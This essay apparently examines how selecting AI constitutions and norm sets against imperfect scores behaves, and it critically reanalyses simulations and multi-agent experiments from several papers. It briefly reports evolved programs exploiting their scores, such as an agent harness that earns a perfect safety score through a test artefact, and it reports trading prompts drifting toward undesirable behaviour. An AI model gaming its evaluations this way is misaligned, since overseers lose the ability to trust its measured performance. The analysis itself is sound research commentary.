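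*value dynamics*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a small-scale test of this kind of arithmetic on two small language models. In each round, a model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the author trained the model on those. The tracked trait was either how often the model chose a risky gamble or how insecure it said its own code was. Across 367 rounds, the spread of the answers in that trait, multiplied by the trait's correlation with the judge's preferences, accounted for about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers lay from the whole pool. This is the breeder's reasoning without i, and the omission makes little difference because i is close to 1 when a judge keeps two of six.

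Measurements from the first round alone predicted the trait at the end of a run with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Most of the change came in the early rounds. In one run, the answers had become nearly identical and the trait had stopped changing, but the trait began to change again after the author added answers from the original model. Most of the remaining forecast error arose because the judge's correlation with the trait drifted as training changed the answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this drift raised the trait in some runs and lowered it in others. A drafter who measures once how well a test tracks worth should therefore not rely on that measurement several generations later.

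### Selecting the luckiest

Luck cannot accumulate over generations, but it can slow improvement. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) analysed a biological model in which offspring inherit only quality. Each newborn's quality is its parent's quality plus a random change, and its score is its own quality plus fresh noise. The K highest-scoring of N newborns become the next parents, with N/K offspring each.

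One might expect average quality to rise faster as K gets smaller. That holds only up to a point. Talyigás and colleagues measure strictness by an exponent γ, defined by K = N^γ, so a smaller γ means stronger selection. They write μ for the spread of the inherited changes divided by the spread of the noise. When both follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than a bell curve, a very large population improves fastest at

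γ = k/(k + 1) × (1 − μ/(2 − kμ))

where k is here 1/μ rounded down. If the noise is three times as large as the inherited changes, then μ = 1/3, k = 3 and the best γ is 1/2. For N = 100,000 that means keeping about 316 parents. Their formulas for the speed of improvement give these figures:

| Parents kept out of 100,000 | Speed, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
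| 316 | 100% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 10 | 40% |

The table shows the shape of the relationship better than the exact optimum, because real populations approach the large-population limit extremely slowly.

With fewer than 316 parents, the pass mark is so high that even the best newborn cannot reach it on quality alone, so every survivor has been very lucky. The few newborns of exceptional quality mostly have ordinary luck, so the filter discards them and their quality is lost for good. With more than 316 parents, the pass mark is low enough for the best newborns to clear it without luck. Talyigás and colleagues call the first case "selection of the luckiest" and the second "selection of the fittest".

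Simulations with normally distributed noise produced the same pattern. In a single screening, by contrast, a stricter filter never makes the average survivor worse if the errors are normal. A strict round can improve the average immediately, but it leaves fewer distinct parents for later rounds. Talyigás and colleagues estimate that when selection is too strict, two randomly chosen individuals have a common ancestor only about 1/μ generations back, which is three generations in the example, regardless of population size. Under milder selection, the number of generations grows with the logarithm of the population size.

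Overly strict selection in this model slows improvement but does not reverse it. The noise is drawn anew at every birth, so offspring do not inherit a parent's lucky score. More testing also removes the slowdown. In the Laplace case, the slowdown disappears once the noise is smaller than the inherited changes, and averaging each score over ten runs would bring noise three times as large as those changes below that level. Test-fitting is different because offspring inherit it and averaging over more runs does not reduce it.

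Norm searches also differ from the model in scale. A search with a hundred candidates leaves little room between screening too mildly and screening too strictly. A norm's worth may also have an upper limit, whereas quality in the model can rise forever.

### A simulation with inherited error

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated errors that candidates do inherit. The simulation's "models" are lists of "beliefs", not language models. Each belief consists of two numbers. The alignment signal a affects the test result, and the true value v is how much good the belief does. A norm set has the same structure if a stands for what each norm adds to the score and v for what it adds to the criterion. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if a is positive and v is negative, without implying any intention.

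Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs. The model's result on that question is the average signal of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly each is activated. A model's fitness F is its average result over all questions that activate at least one of its beliefs. To fill the next generation, the program draws parents at random with probability proportional to e^(βF), where β is the selection strength. The draw does not use true value. At β = 5, a model whose F is 0.2 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent, and at β = 15 it is 20 times as likely.

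Eicher's earlier write-up, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, describes a simulation of 300 models with 50 beliefs each, drawn from a pool of 3,000, over 100 generations, with 50 runs per setting. The simulation has five levels. Levels 0 to 3 keep the test fixed, and level 4 varies the questions and lets the test change.

| Level | Pool of beliefs | Copying | What Eicher varied |
|---|---|---|---|
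| 0 | One normal distribution | Exact | ρ or β, one at a time |
| 1 | One normal distribution | Exact | ρ and β together |
| 2 | Three clusters | Exact | Share of the deceptive cluster, and β |
| 3 | Three clusters | Exact, or with mutation | β, and how questions activate beliefs |

At levels 0 and 1, signal and value are jointly normal with averages of zero, and ρ is the correlation between them. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

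1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

If ρ = 0, a quarter of all beliefs look good on the test but are bad. If ρ = 0.5, the arcsine is π/6 and the share is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, or about 17%. If ρ = 0.8, it is about 10%. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal and so look good on the test, which means that even at ρ = 0.8 about one in five of these is bad.

### Exact copying finds the best of the first 300

At level 0, the final score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across values of ρ. Final value rose from −0.028 (indistinguishable from zero) at ρ = 0 to 0.398 at ρ = 1. The share of deceptive beliefs in the final population, which Eicher calls the deceptive ratio, fell from 0.347 to zero.

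Simple arithmetic reproduces these results. The average signal of 50 random beliefs has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14, and the highest of 300 such averages is about 0.41. The loop therefore found roughly what a single screening of the first 300 models would have found. Without new variation, selection can only spread a model that was there at the start. Eicher similarly concludes that without mutation the outcome depends mainly on chance and the initial conditions.

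Final value was close to ρ times the final score, as regression to the mean predicts. (The published values fit an average per belief, although the paper defines a model's value as a sum.) Selection can also explain the increase in deceptive beliefs, whose share grew from 0.25 to 0.347 at ρ = 0. If selection lifts the average signal to 0.4, about 66% of beliefs have a positive signal, and half of those are bad because the test has no relation to value, giving a deceptive share of 0.33.

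Selection strength (β) made little difference to final value or the deceptive ratio. As β rose from 1 to 15, final value stayed between 0.174 and 0.227 and the deceptive ratio between 0.190 and 0.214. Strong selection mostly shortened the time before one lineage took over. When Eicher varied ρ and β together at level 1, stronger selection went with slightly lower value where ρ was below 0.6, but there was no clear effect on the deceptive ratio.

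Because these runs copy whole sets, a winner with an average signal of 0.4 still has negative signals in about a third of its beliefs. A constitution can likewise contain several norms that lower its score, as long as its other norms make up for them.

### Does a 10% deceptive cluster grow to 32%?

For level 2 Eicher replaced the single distribution with three clusters:

| Cluster | Average value | Average signal |
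|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The final deceptive ratio was 0.318 when the deceptive cluster's proportion was set to 0.1, and 0.553 when it was set to 0.5. Eicher calls it troubling that the final proportion exceeds the initial one even when few beliefs are deceptive at the start.

But 0.1 sets how many beliefs come from the cluster named "deceptive", while 0.318 counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it comes from. The clusters overlap. According to the earlier write-up, the standard deviation within each cluster is 0.5 for value and 0.3 for signal. On those figures, 91% of the beliefs in the deceptive cluster count as deceptive, but so do 31% of those in the neutral cluster and 8% of those in the benign one.

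The setting of 0.1 is not quite a 10% share either. The earlier write-up gives the benign and neutral clusters weights of 0.3 each. A third weight of 0.1 brings the total to 0.7, so the deceptive cluster supplies 14% of the beliefs. The April paper seems to use the same weights, since it says that a setting of 0.3 makes the three clusters equal. If it also kept the same spreads, the deceptive ratio before selection can be calculated:

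| Setting for the deceptive cluster | Deceptive ratio at the start | Ratio if all neutral beliefs vanished | Final ratio Eicher reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.553 |

In the first case, the ratio rose from about 0.30 to 0.318. Nearly all of the apparent threefold increase comes from comparing two different quantities. More than half of the beliefs that counted as deceptive at the start came from outside the deceptive cluster.

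Selection removes neutral beliefs because their signals are lower, but this does not explain the small rise that remains. At this setting, a neutral belief is about as likely to count as deceptive as the average belief, and removing all of them would have lowered the ratio slightly. Selection also makes beliefs with negative signals rarer, and these can never count as deceptive. With both effects included, the best of 300 random models would have a ratio of about 0.31, and chance could account for the rest. The spread between runs, 0.063, is also about what we would expect if each run ended with copies of a single model of 50 random beliefs.

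At the setting of 0.5, the loss of neutral beliefs accounts for most of the rise from 0.52 to 0.553, because the average belief is much more likely than a neutral one to count as deceptive.

Eicher gave the deceptive and benign clusters the same average signal, so selection could change their ratio only by chance. As a model of norms, this is a value test that cannot distinguish one kind of bad norm from the good ones, because both score equally well.

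### Mutation raises the score and leaves value behind

At level 3, Eicher allowed mutation, which can replace a copied belief with a random one from the pool. In the earlier write-up's settings, each belief has a 1% chance of replacement, which comes to one new belief for every two copies. The benign, neutral and deceptive clusters had weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

At β = 15, the final score was 0.698 with exact copying and 0.962 with mutation. With the earlier write-up's settings, the starting average was 0.55, and the best of 300 random models would score about 0.70. Exact copying again stopped at the best model of the first generation, while mutation let selection build combinations that no initial model contained. Selection strength also mattered with mutation, because there was always new variation to select from.

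Eicher also tried questions that activate related beliefs together, which raised the score to only 0.712 without mutation but to 0.992 with it. He suggests that beliefs with low signals can then spread alongside related ones with high signals, much as neighbouring genes do. This may happen, but the published results don't show how many low-signal beliefs spread this way, because they give only totals for score, value and deceptive beliefs.

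True value did not rise with the score. With mutation, it fell from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15. Eicher concludes that even small random changes between generations let evolution support deceptive beliefs. But the fall could have a simpler explanation, which doesn't require selection to favour deceptive beliefs over benign ones. With these settings, the pool starts with an average value of −0.04 and four deceptive-cluster beliefs for every three benign ones. Selection strong enough to raise the average signal to 0.96 would remove most neutral beliefs and keep the other two clusters at four to three. That would bring the average value to about −0.085, close to the −0.083 Eicher reports.

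More importantly, the extra 0.26 points of score came with no increase in value. The breeder's equation predicts this, since the correlation between signal and value across the whole pool is about −0.07 on these settings. A drafter who saw the score rise from 0.55 to 0.96 would have no evidence that the norm sets had improved.

Whether mutation would do the same under a better test is a separate matter, and levels 0 to 3 leave it open. Eicher used only exact copying with the single normal distribution and added mutation only after introducing the clusters. But the end point under the normal distribution is easy to calculate. Suppose mutation and selection went on until a model held the 50 beliefs with the highest signals out of 3,000:

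| Correlation of signal and value | Deceptive share at the start | Deceptive share at the end | Average value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 17% | about 8% | 1.24 |
| 0.8 | 10% | about 0.1% | 1.99 |

With a correlation of 0.5 or 0.8, repeated screening would remove most deceptive beliefs and raise value far above the 0.2 or so that exact copying reached at ρ = 0.5. This assumes that the correlation holds among the most extreme beliefs, where it can fail, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law. If the pool contains even a small cluster of bad beliefs with higher signals than any good one, the same process would fill the model with those bad beliefs.

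## What happened when rule sets for AI agents were evolved against a fixed score?

In Eicher's simulation, a norm is a pair of numbers, so its true value is known by definition. Two experiments from 2026 used norms written in English, which language models followed. Nobody knows the true value of these norms, but both studies published the winning rules, so readers can compare those rules with the score used to select them.

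### Four constitutions in the grid world

Kumar and colleagues compared their evolved constitution with three others in the grid world. The first, "Zero-Sum", tells agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put themselves first. The second, "HHH", tells them to be helpful, harmless and honest, based on principles used by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third in a single attempt. OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B played all six agents and rewrote the constitutions during the search.

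| Constitution | Productivity | Agents alive at the end | Conflict | Stability Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| HHH | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Claude's single attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

These are averages over ten runs. The highest possible score is 0.6, because the Overseer always removes four of the six agents. The two survivors together add 0.1, and productivity can add at most 0.5. The agents killed one another under Zero-Sum, but the other three constitutions all earned the same 0.1 for survival. The survival term was meant to protect the worst-off, but it didn't separate these three, so the evolved constitution's lead of 0.307 over HHH came entirely from productivity.

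The search began with Zero-Sum and had eliminated conflict by the fourth round, when the score was 0.147. The score later rose to 0.577 in round 23, and almost all of that gain came from productivity. A constitution called "Altruistic Helper" scored only 0.22 because its agents passed resources to one another instead of depositing them, and helping a teammate raises the score only if it leads to a deposit.

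Kumar and colleagues also tried 27 combinations of weights for the three terms. The evolved constitution always beat HHH, and HHH always beat Zero-Sum. Without a new term, any set of positive weights would give the same order, because the evolved constitution matches or beats HHH on every term and HHH beats Zero-Sum on every term.

The comparison with Claude's constitution is uneven because the two models were given different information. According to the paper, Claude knew the objective, but the prompt printed in the appendix describes the map, the actions and the Overseer without giving the formula, and it includes the statement that there is "no explicit winner". The rewriting model was given the score each time, and its prompt also included questions about whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns. Some of the gap between 0.332 and 0.556 may come from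 this extra information rather than from repeated screening. The question about specificity also weakens Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that evolution favours concrete rules over abstract ones, since it called for specific rules.

The productivity figures need some caution. The two projects require 300 units of resources, and according to the paper, an agent gathers one unit per turn. Six agents could gather at most 240 units in 40 turns, even if the Overseer removed nobody and no agent spent a turn moving. A productivity of 91% is impossible under those rules, so the program must differ from its description.

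### Do the winning rules match the terms of the score?

The appendix prints all seven evolved rules in full. They line up closely with what the score counts:

| Feature | Place in the score | What the evolved rules say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Weight 0.5 | Deposit at once, gather what the team needs, go for the largest shortage, give surplus to teammates |
| Survival | Weight 0.3 | Keep your own deposits above those of the lowest teammate |
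| Conflict | Weight −0.2 | Do not attack or steal unless attacked in the same turn |
| Honesty | Not counted | Nothing |
| Fair division of work | Not counted | Nothing |

The survival rule cannot raise the number of survivors, because the Overseer removes the lowest contributor no matter how much the agents deposit. If an agent avoids removal by following the rule, another agent is removed instead. The rule may still raise the score, since agents deposit more when they compete to avoid last place.

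The rules on messages cover only when to send them: an agent should broadcast when it finds a rich cluster of resources and otherwise avoid broadcasting. Under HHH, 62.2% of actions were social, mostly messages, compared with 0.9% under the evolved constitution. The score has no term for messages, but an agent can do only one thing per turn, so each message uses a turn it could have spent gathering or depositing.

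Honesty may be missing from the rules because it is missing from the score, but this is an inference. Zero-Sum, the starting point, had no honesty rule either, and Kumar and colleagues did not run the search with honesty in the score. There is also no evidence that the evolved agents lied. The paper prints three broadcasts from one run, and all three report finding stone.

A trading game studied by Niranjani and colleagues gives the inference some support. Six traders exchange goods, and each tries to collect the items on a private list. The score has the same formula as in the grid world, but the conflict term counts deceptive proposals and rejected offers. Here the search did produce an honesty rule, never to offer more of a resource than you have, and gave it top priority. According to its one-line summary, the rule is meant to reduce conflict. It covers exactly the kind of deception that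 the program counts. A trader can still lie about what it needs without breaking any rule or losing points.

The penalty for rejected offers also shaped the rules. Another evolved rule allows traders to reject a proposal only if they lack the goods requested. Refusing a bad bargain wrongs nobody, so this rule is hard to defend except as a way to raise the score. A higher-ranked rule softens it by letting traders consider refusing goods they do not need.

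It is less clear whether these rules changed behaviour. The paper's tables list conflict as zero in every trading run, but the scores in the same tables contradict this. With two of six traders surviving, the score equals half the productivity plus 0.1, minus a fifth of the conflict measure, so a reader can calculate conflict from the score and productivity. Average conflict comes to about 0.14 with no constitution, 0.12 with the evolved one and 0.05 with rules that the traders wrote themselves. The evolved rules addressed both parts of the conflict term but hardly lowered it. The overall scores of the three methods, between 0.42 and 0.44, did not differ significantly.

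Niranjani and colleagues also tested an evolved constitution in the grid world. Its seven rules have the same names and order as those of Kumar and colleagues' winner, and almost the same wording, although the paper describes a search that started from a blank constitution. This successful constitution is probably the same rule set or a close descendant, not an independent rediscovery.

These grid-world runs lasted 80 turns instead of 40, which gave the Overseer time to remove every agent, and the appendix reports that none survived any run. The best run under the evolved constitution still scored 0.500, because the agents finished both projects without conflict before they were all removed. No constitution could have saved them, so the deaths are not a fault of the rules. But the "Stability Score" is a poor measure of how well the agents fared, since it can be 0.5 when all of them are dead.

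### Lucky runs and the number of populations

The winning rule set scored 0.577 during the search but about 0.551 in new runs, a small case of the optimizer's curse. It still scored far above HHH and Claude's constitution, so selection on noise explains only part of its measured lead.

Noise is a bigger problem when the differences are smaller, as in Kumar and colleagues' comparison of searches with one and three populations. In the three-population search, three groups of ten constitutions evolve side by side, and every five rounds each group passes copies of its best two to the next group.

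| Search | Populations | Rounds | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 0.530 |

Kumar and colleagues say the extra populations helped avoid dead ends by keeping more variety. Search 3, for example, got stuck on constitutions under which agents spent 65% of their actions on communication. Separate populations are a sensible remedy, but they also mean more attempts. According to the published algorithm, each population tests one new constitution per round, so search 4 tested about 90 and each single-population search about 30. The three single-population searches together also tested about 90, and the best of them reached 0.536, but search 5 reached 0.530 with only about 33. Five searches are too few to separate the effect of variety from the effects of extra attempts and luck.

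The same scoring method and language model produced winning rule sets with scores from 0.255 to 0.577, so what survived depended on which variants happened to appear as well as on how they were scored.

Two runs per constitution can also be too few to keep the evolved rules effective. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a program to evolve rules for harming an opposing team. With two runs per candidate, the rules became less harmful in later rounds, while with five they stayed effective.

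### The best rules become the worst

Niranjani and colleagues got their clearest result from the shared-pool game mentioned earlier, which economists call a public goods game. Each of six players receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into the pool. The program multiplies the pool by a number m and divides it equally among the players. A player may also spend tokens to punish another, and each token spent takes three from the target. Every ten rounds the Overseer removes the poorest player, and the game ends after 40 rounds.

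At m = 1.5, if six players put in 10 tokens each, they each get 15 back. But a player who keeps their 10 tokens while the others contribute ends the round with 22.5, so each player has a reason to contribute less.

The search ran with the multiplier m at 1.5 and produced three rules. Each player should contribute 10 tokens every round, spend at most one token per round on punishing players who contributed less, and announce that it will contribute fully. Niranjani and colleagues compared these rules with having no constitution and with what they call deliberation, in which players began without rules and proposed and voted on amendments every ten rounds. The researchers then lowered the multiplier and left the evolved rules unchanged.

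At m = 0.75, 10 tokens in the pool become 7.5. Six players who obey the first rule each lose 2.5 tokens per round compared with keeping everything. The second rule requires them to punish anyone who doesn't join in.

| Multiplier | Evolved rules | Deliberated rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.470 | 0.380 | 0.332 |
| 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.465 | 0.422 |
| 0.75 | 0.477 | 0.536 | 0.513 |

These are average Stability Scores over ten runs. The evolved rules went from best to worst, although their own score rose slightly.

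The meaning of that rise depends on how the program measured productivity, which the paper describes in two ways. The body calls the measure "pool utilization", which suggests that contributing would earn points even when it wastes tokens. The appendix defines it as the players' average wealth divided by the wealth they would have if everybody always contributed everything. The results fit the appendix's definition, because the constitution that orders full contribution came last, which would be very unlikely if the score rewarded use of the pool.

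The appendix's definition also explains why the evolved score barely moved. Removed players stop earning, so the six players earn for 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 and 40 rounds, an average of 30 out of 40. Full contribution therefore gives a productivity of 0.75 and a total score of 0.475 at any multiplier. The yardstick shrinks together with the players' earnings. Multiplying productivity back out gives the average wealth per player in tokens:

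| Multiplier | Evolved rules | Deliberated rules | No rules | If all kept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 444 | 338 | 284 | 300 |
| 1.0 | 300 | 292 | 261 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 226 | 263 | 251 | 300 |

Under the evolved rules, the players' wealth fell by half while their score rose by 0.007. Someone watching only the score would have missed the loss, which shows up only in a comparison with other rules at the same multiplier.

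At any one multiplier, more wealth means a higher score, so a search run at m = 0.75 would have favoured keeping the tokens. Players who kept everything would have scored the full 0.6. The harm came from screening rules under one set of payoffs and then applying the winner under another. Nothing in the evolved text limits it to games where contributing increases the group's wealth. "Contribute as long as the pool returns more than it takes" would have scored the same during the search, so the screening would not have favoured it.

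Niranjani and colleagues conclude that deliberation adapts to the incentives because the players see the game they are in. At all three multipliers, deliberated rules did beat having no rules. But the result at m = 1.0 suggests that adapting to the incentives was not the only cause. At that multiplier, a contribution neither creates nor destroys wealth, so better decisions about contributing cannot explain why players with deliberated rules ended up with 292 tokens and players without rules with 261.

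Deliberation can also fail when conditions change. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) had agents in a fishing game write rules as short programs, which the game carried out. Writing rules this way raised the survival of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the catch could not support everyone.

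### Did evolution discover punishment?

The results favor the evolved rules when conditions stay the same. They averaged 0.472 in the main public goods comparison, against 0.376 for deliberation, and 0.458 in the grid world, against 0.319 for deliberation. Their scores also varied much less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.004 against 0.032 in the public goods game and 0.017 against 0.091 in the grid world. Some of this consistency comes from the setup, because every run with evolved rules used the same text, while each deliberating group wrote its own.

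Niranjani and colleagues put particular weight on punishment. In 30 deliberation runs, the players never proposed that anyone should pay to punish another player, which is known to sustain cooperation in experiments with people. The deliberated constitutions contained penalties in 29 of the 30 runs, but these were deductions for some authority to impose, and no part of the program imposed them. The evolved rule has the players punish each other, which makes free-riding a net loss. At m = 1.5, a lone free-rider gains 7.5 tokens, then loses 15 if each of the other five spends one token on punishment.

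"Discovered" overstates this, however, because the rewriting model's instructions explained the punishment action, gave the formula for the score and stated that full contribution was best for the group. The criteria in a separate prompt for judging the rules included resistance to free-riding and strategic use of punishment. The printed prompts for deliberation mention neither the formula nor the punishment action, though players knew of the action from the game itself. Ten of the 30 deliberation runs used the trading game, which has no punishment action.

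It is also unclear whether the punishment rule contributed to the result. The same constitution requires everybody to contribute fully, and the wealth figures show that nearly everybody did, so there was little to punish. Niranjani and colleagues do not report running the constitution without the rule, which would have shown whether the threat of punishment mattered.

The figures even suggest that players punished more when no rule told them to. In one run at m = 1.0 without a constitution, productivity was 0.643, or an average of 257 tokens per player. They should have had 300 however much they contributed. The run's score, 0.416, is also 0.0055 lower than its productivity and survival would give. Both gaps are what one would expect if the players had spent about 3% of all tokens on punishment, since each token spent this way also removes three from the target. However, the paper's table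 lists conflict as zero.

If this reading is right, it explains the puzzle at m = 1.0. Players without rules wasted wealth on punishing one another, those with deliberated rules wasted less, and those under the evolved rules wasted almost none. The evolved punishment rule may have helped because it limited punishment to one token per round. The conflict term in this game counts tokens spent on punishment, so keeping that number low directly improved the score.

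### The missing second measure

Both studies measured the quality of the constitutions only by the Stability Score and its parts. The researchers recorded what the agents did, but they did not count false statements, check how evenly the work was divided, or ask independent judges to assess the winning rules. Niranjani and colleagues came closest to an independent test by changing the multiplier, but this applied the same measure under new conditions. The experiments therefore establish that evolved rules can score well and that they follow the score's terms closely, but not how many high scorers were false passes.

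A second measure is most useful if the search cannot influence it, because a search can exploit the score it is given. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), users of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, describe this as a frequent problem. One user's search produced a new kind of list that redefined "length". *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that an evolved program for running AI agents got a perfect safety score on the search tasks, but only because of an artefact of the test. A constitution in the grid world cannot rewrite the scoring code, so it can exploit the score only through what the agents do.

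*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) reports several measures. A language model proposes ways to influence 80 simulated agents, and every ten steps the program picks one of six candidates. When it picked only for cooperation, cooperation reached 0.873, but autonomy fell to 0.867 and fairness to 0.888. With limits on fear, misleading claims and pressure, cooperation was 0.770, autonomy 0.985 and fairness 0.982.

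The simulation's equations produce much of the apparent trade-off between a higher score and what the score leaves out. In these equations, more exposure to influence makes an agent more likely to cooperate and lowers its measured autonomy. Given the observed difference in autonomy, the equations alone would raise cooperation from 0.770 to about 0.85. The candidates are also influence campaigns rather than norms, and the survivors are not rewritten over generations.

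*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) is closer to an evolutionary test. A language model varies the prompts that guide trading agents, and success in the market determines which prompts survive. Nobody specifies a score, and the agents have no information that they are under selection. The prompts still evolved towards undesirable behaviour, which supports the earlier point that selection can produce such drift without anyone intending it. But these are prompts for competing traders, not a constitution shared by a society. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have evolved shared norm sets on one score and then judged the winners by a separate criterion.

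## Which principles survive when the filter is agreement with recorded human choices?

The constitutions evolved in simulated societies had to satisfy a formula that the experimenters wrote. A drafter who distrusts such formulas can test principles against people's choices instead. AI developers already have large collections of these choices, in which people compared two answers to the same question and marked the better one. A principle such as "choose the more polite answer" passes if applying it usually gives the answer the person chose. This filter selects principles that predict people's choices, even if they aren't the reasons for those choices.

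### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method proposed by Anthropic, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with recorded judgements and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Their program has five steps:

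1. A language model reads a pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The program groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to each pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. The program discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that make the predictions worse. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

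These steps don't depend on whether the choices were good. Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in part of AlpacaEval, a collection of people's choices between answers to instructions. The program produced a constitution from 65 reversed choices, and with it OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 66% of other reversed choices, compared with 27% for a judge without a constitution. With the original choices, a constitution made little difference because the model already tended to prefer the same answers as people.

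### Hashtags and bullet points

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes each principle by its coverage, the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those pairs on which it picks the person's choice. A principle that applies to 20 of 100 pairs and gets 14 of them right has a coverage of 20% and an accuracy of 70%.

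Researchers tested Inverse Constitutional AI on AlpacaEval and two other collections. Chatbot Arena contains choices by users of a public service for comparing models, and PRISM contains conversations that often raise social and ethical questions. Using six language models for each collection gave 18 configurations. In each, the program cut 400 proposed principles to 100 by grouping them. It then built a constitution of 30 by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs.

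The first ten principles from one AlpacaEval run favour answers that use bullet points, include more specific hashtags or avoid unnecessary spacing. Such principles can survive for different reasons.

A principle about hashtags applies to very few requests, so luck can make it look accurate. With DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the median selected principle applied to 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520, and the median accuracy was 100%. A principle unrelated to people's choices would get both pairs right a quarter of the time. On new pairs, the average accuracy of the selected principles fell from 88% to 59%. Findeis and colleagues' 10% rule would have removed most of the selected principles, but Clifford and colleagues did not apply it.

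Bullet points can reliably predict readers' choices even if no reader cares about them. Suppose readers care only about accuracy and always choose the more accurate answer, which is also the one with bullet points in 70 of 100 pairs. The principle "Choose the answer with bullet points" then matches their choices 70% of the time. Treating it as something readers value would be a validity error rather than a sampling error, because more pairs of the same kind would confirm the 70% figure.

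The principle that gives the true reason may score lower than the one that gives the false reason. "Choose the more accurate answer" would score 100% if the voting model could always tell which answer was more accurate. If it can tell only 65% of the time, the bullet-point principle scores higher. The filter therefore favours features that a language model can detect easily. But some readers may actually find bullet points clearer, and the recorded choices don't show which explanation is right.

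The score also can't show which constitution is right, because different constitutions can score almost the same. On PRISM, constitutions produced with DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini matched 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices. The DeepSeek constitution included understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while the GPT-4o-mini constitution included detailed cleaning steps and practical advice on cash flow.

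### Rewriting principles and screening them again

Clifford and colleagues also tested a refinement loop called ICAI+. It applies each new principle to up to 100 training pairs and discards it early if its coverage is below 2% or 4%, depending on the configuration, or if its accuracy is below about 55%. If the accuracy is between about 55% and 65%, a language model receives some pairs the principle got wrong and some it got right, and rewrites the principle to correct the mistakes without losing the successes. The new version goes back into the pool, and the loop continues until 50 principles have passed.

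The rewriting model works from the test items themselves, much as Bob's passers-by could read the sentence on his poster. It might therefore add exceptions that fit those pairs and nothing else. One refined principle asks for accurate instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case it asks for accuracy. On new pairs, however, the refined principles did better than the original ones:

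| Average over 18 configurations | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage per principle, new pairs | 17% | 50% |
| Accuracy per principle, training pairs | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy per principle, new pairs | 59.6% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote, new pairs | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy of a language model using the constitution, new pairs | 64.5% | 65.5% |

The first three rows average the published figures for the separate configurations. The original principles were more accurate in training, but their accuracy fell by about 12 points on new pairs, compared with about 3 for the refined ones. Broader principles are less likely to score well by luck because each one has to be right on more pairs. Rewriting principles also helped, beyond the benefit of discarding some early. In a separate comparison, majority votes by ten rewritten principles were more accurate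 than votes by ten that had passed without a rewrite.

The last row of the table improved by only one point. Nearly all of that gain came from AlpacaEval, where accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 points. It rose by 0.2 on Chatbot Arena and fell by 0.4 on PRISM, the collection chosen for its social and ethical content. Clifford and colleagues conclude that coverage and accuracy are poor guides to how well a whole constitution predicts choices. Several accurate principles may repeat one another, and a language model that can already predict what people tend to like can make up for a weak list.

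### One constitution, several decision rules

A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict, so its effect depends on how somebody applies it. Clifford and colleagues compared the answers chosen by a language model that read the whole constitution with those chosen by a simple majority of the principles' votes. The two methods agreed 73.4% of the time with the original principles and 78.4% with the refined ones, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

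Language models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both treated a principle as relevant, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its tables give 72.2%.) Some of this disagreement is noise, because a single model agreed with its own earlier vote only 80.5% of the time. The rest comes from differences in how the models read the text, which refining the principles hardly reduced. Whether a principle passes may therefore depend on which model applies it.

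### Cutting 58 principles to 15

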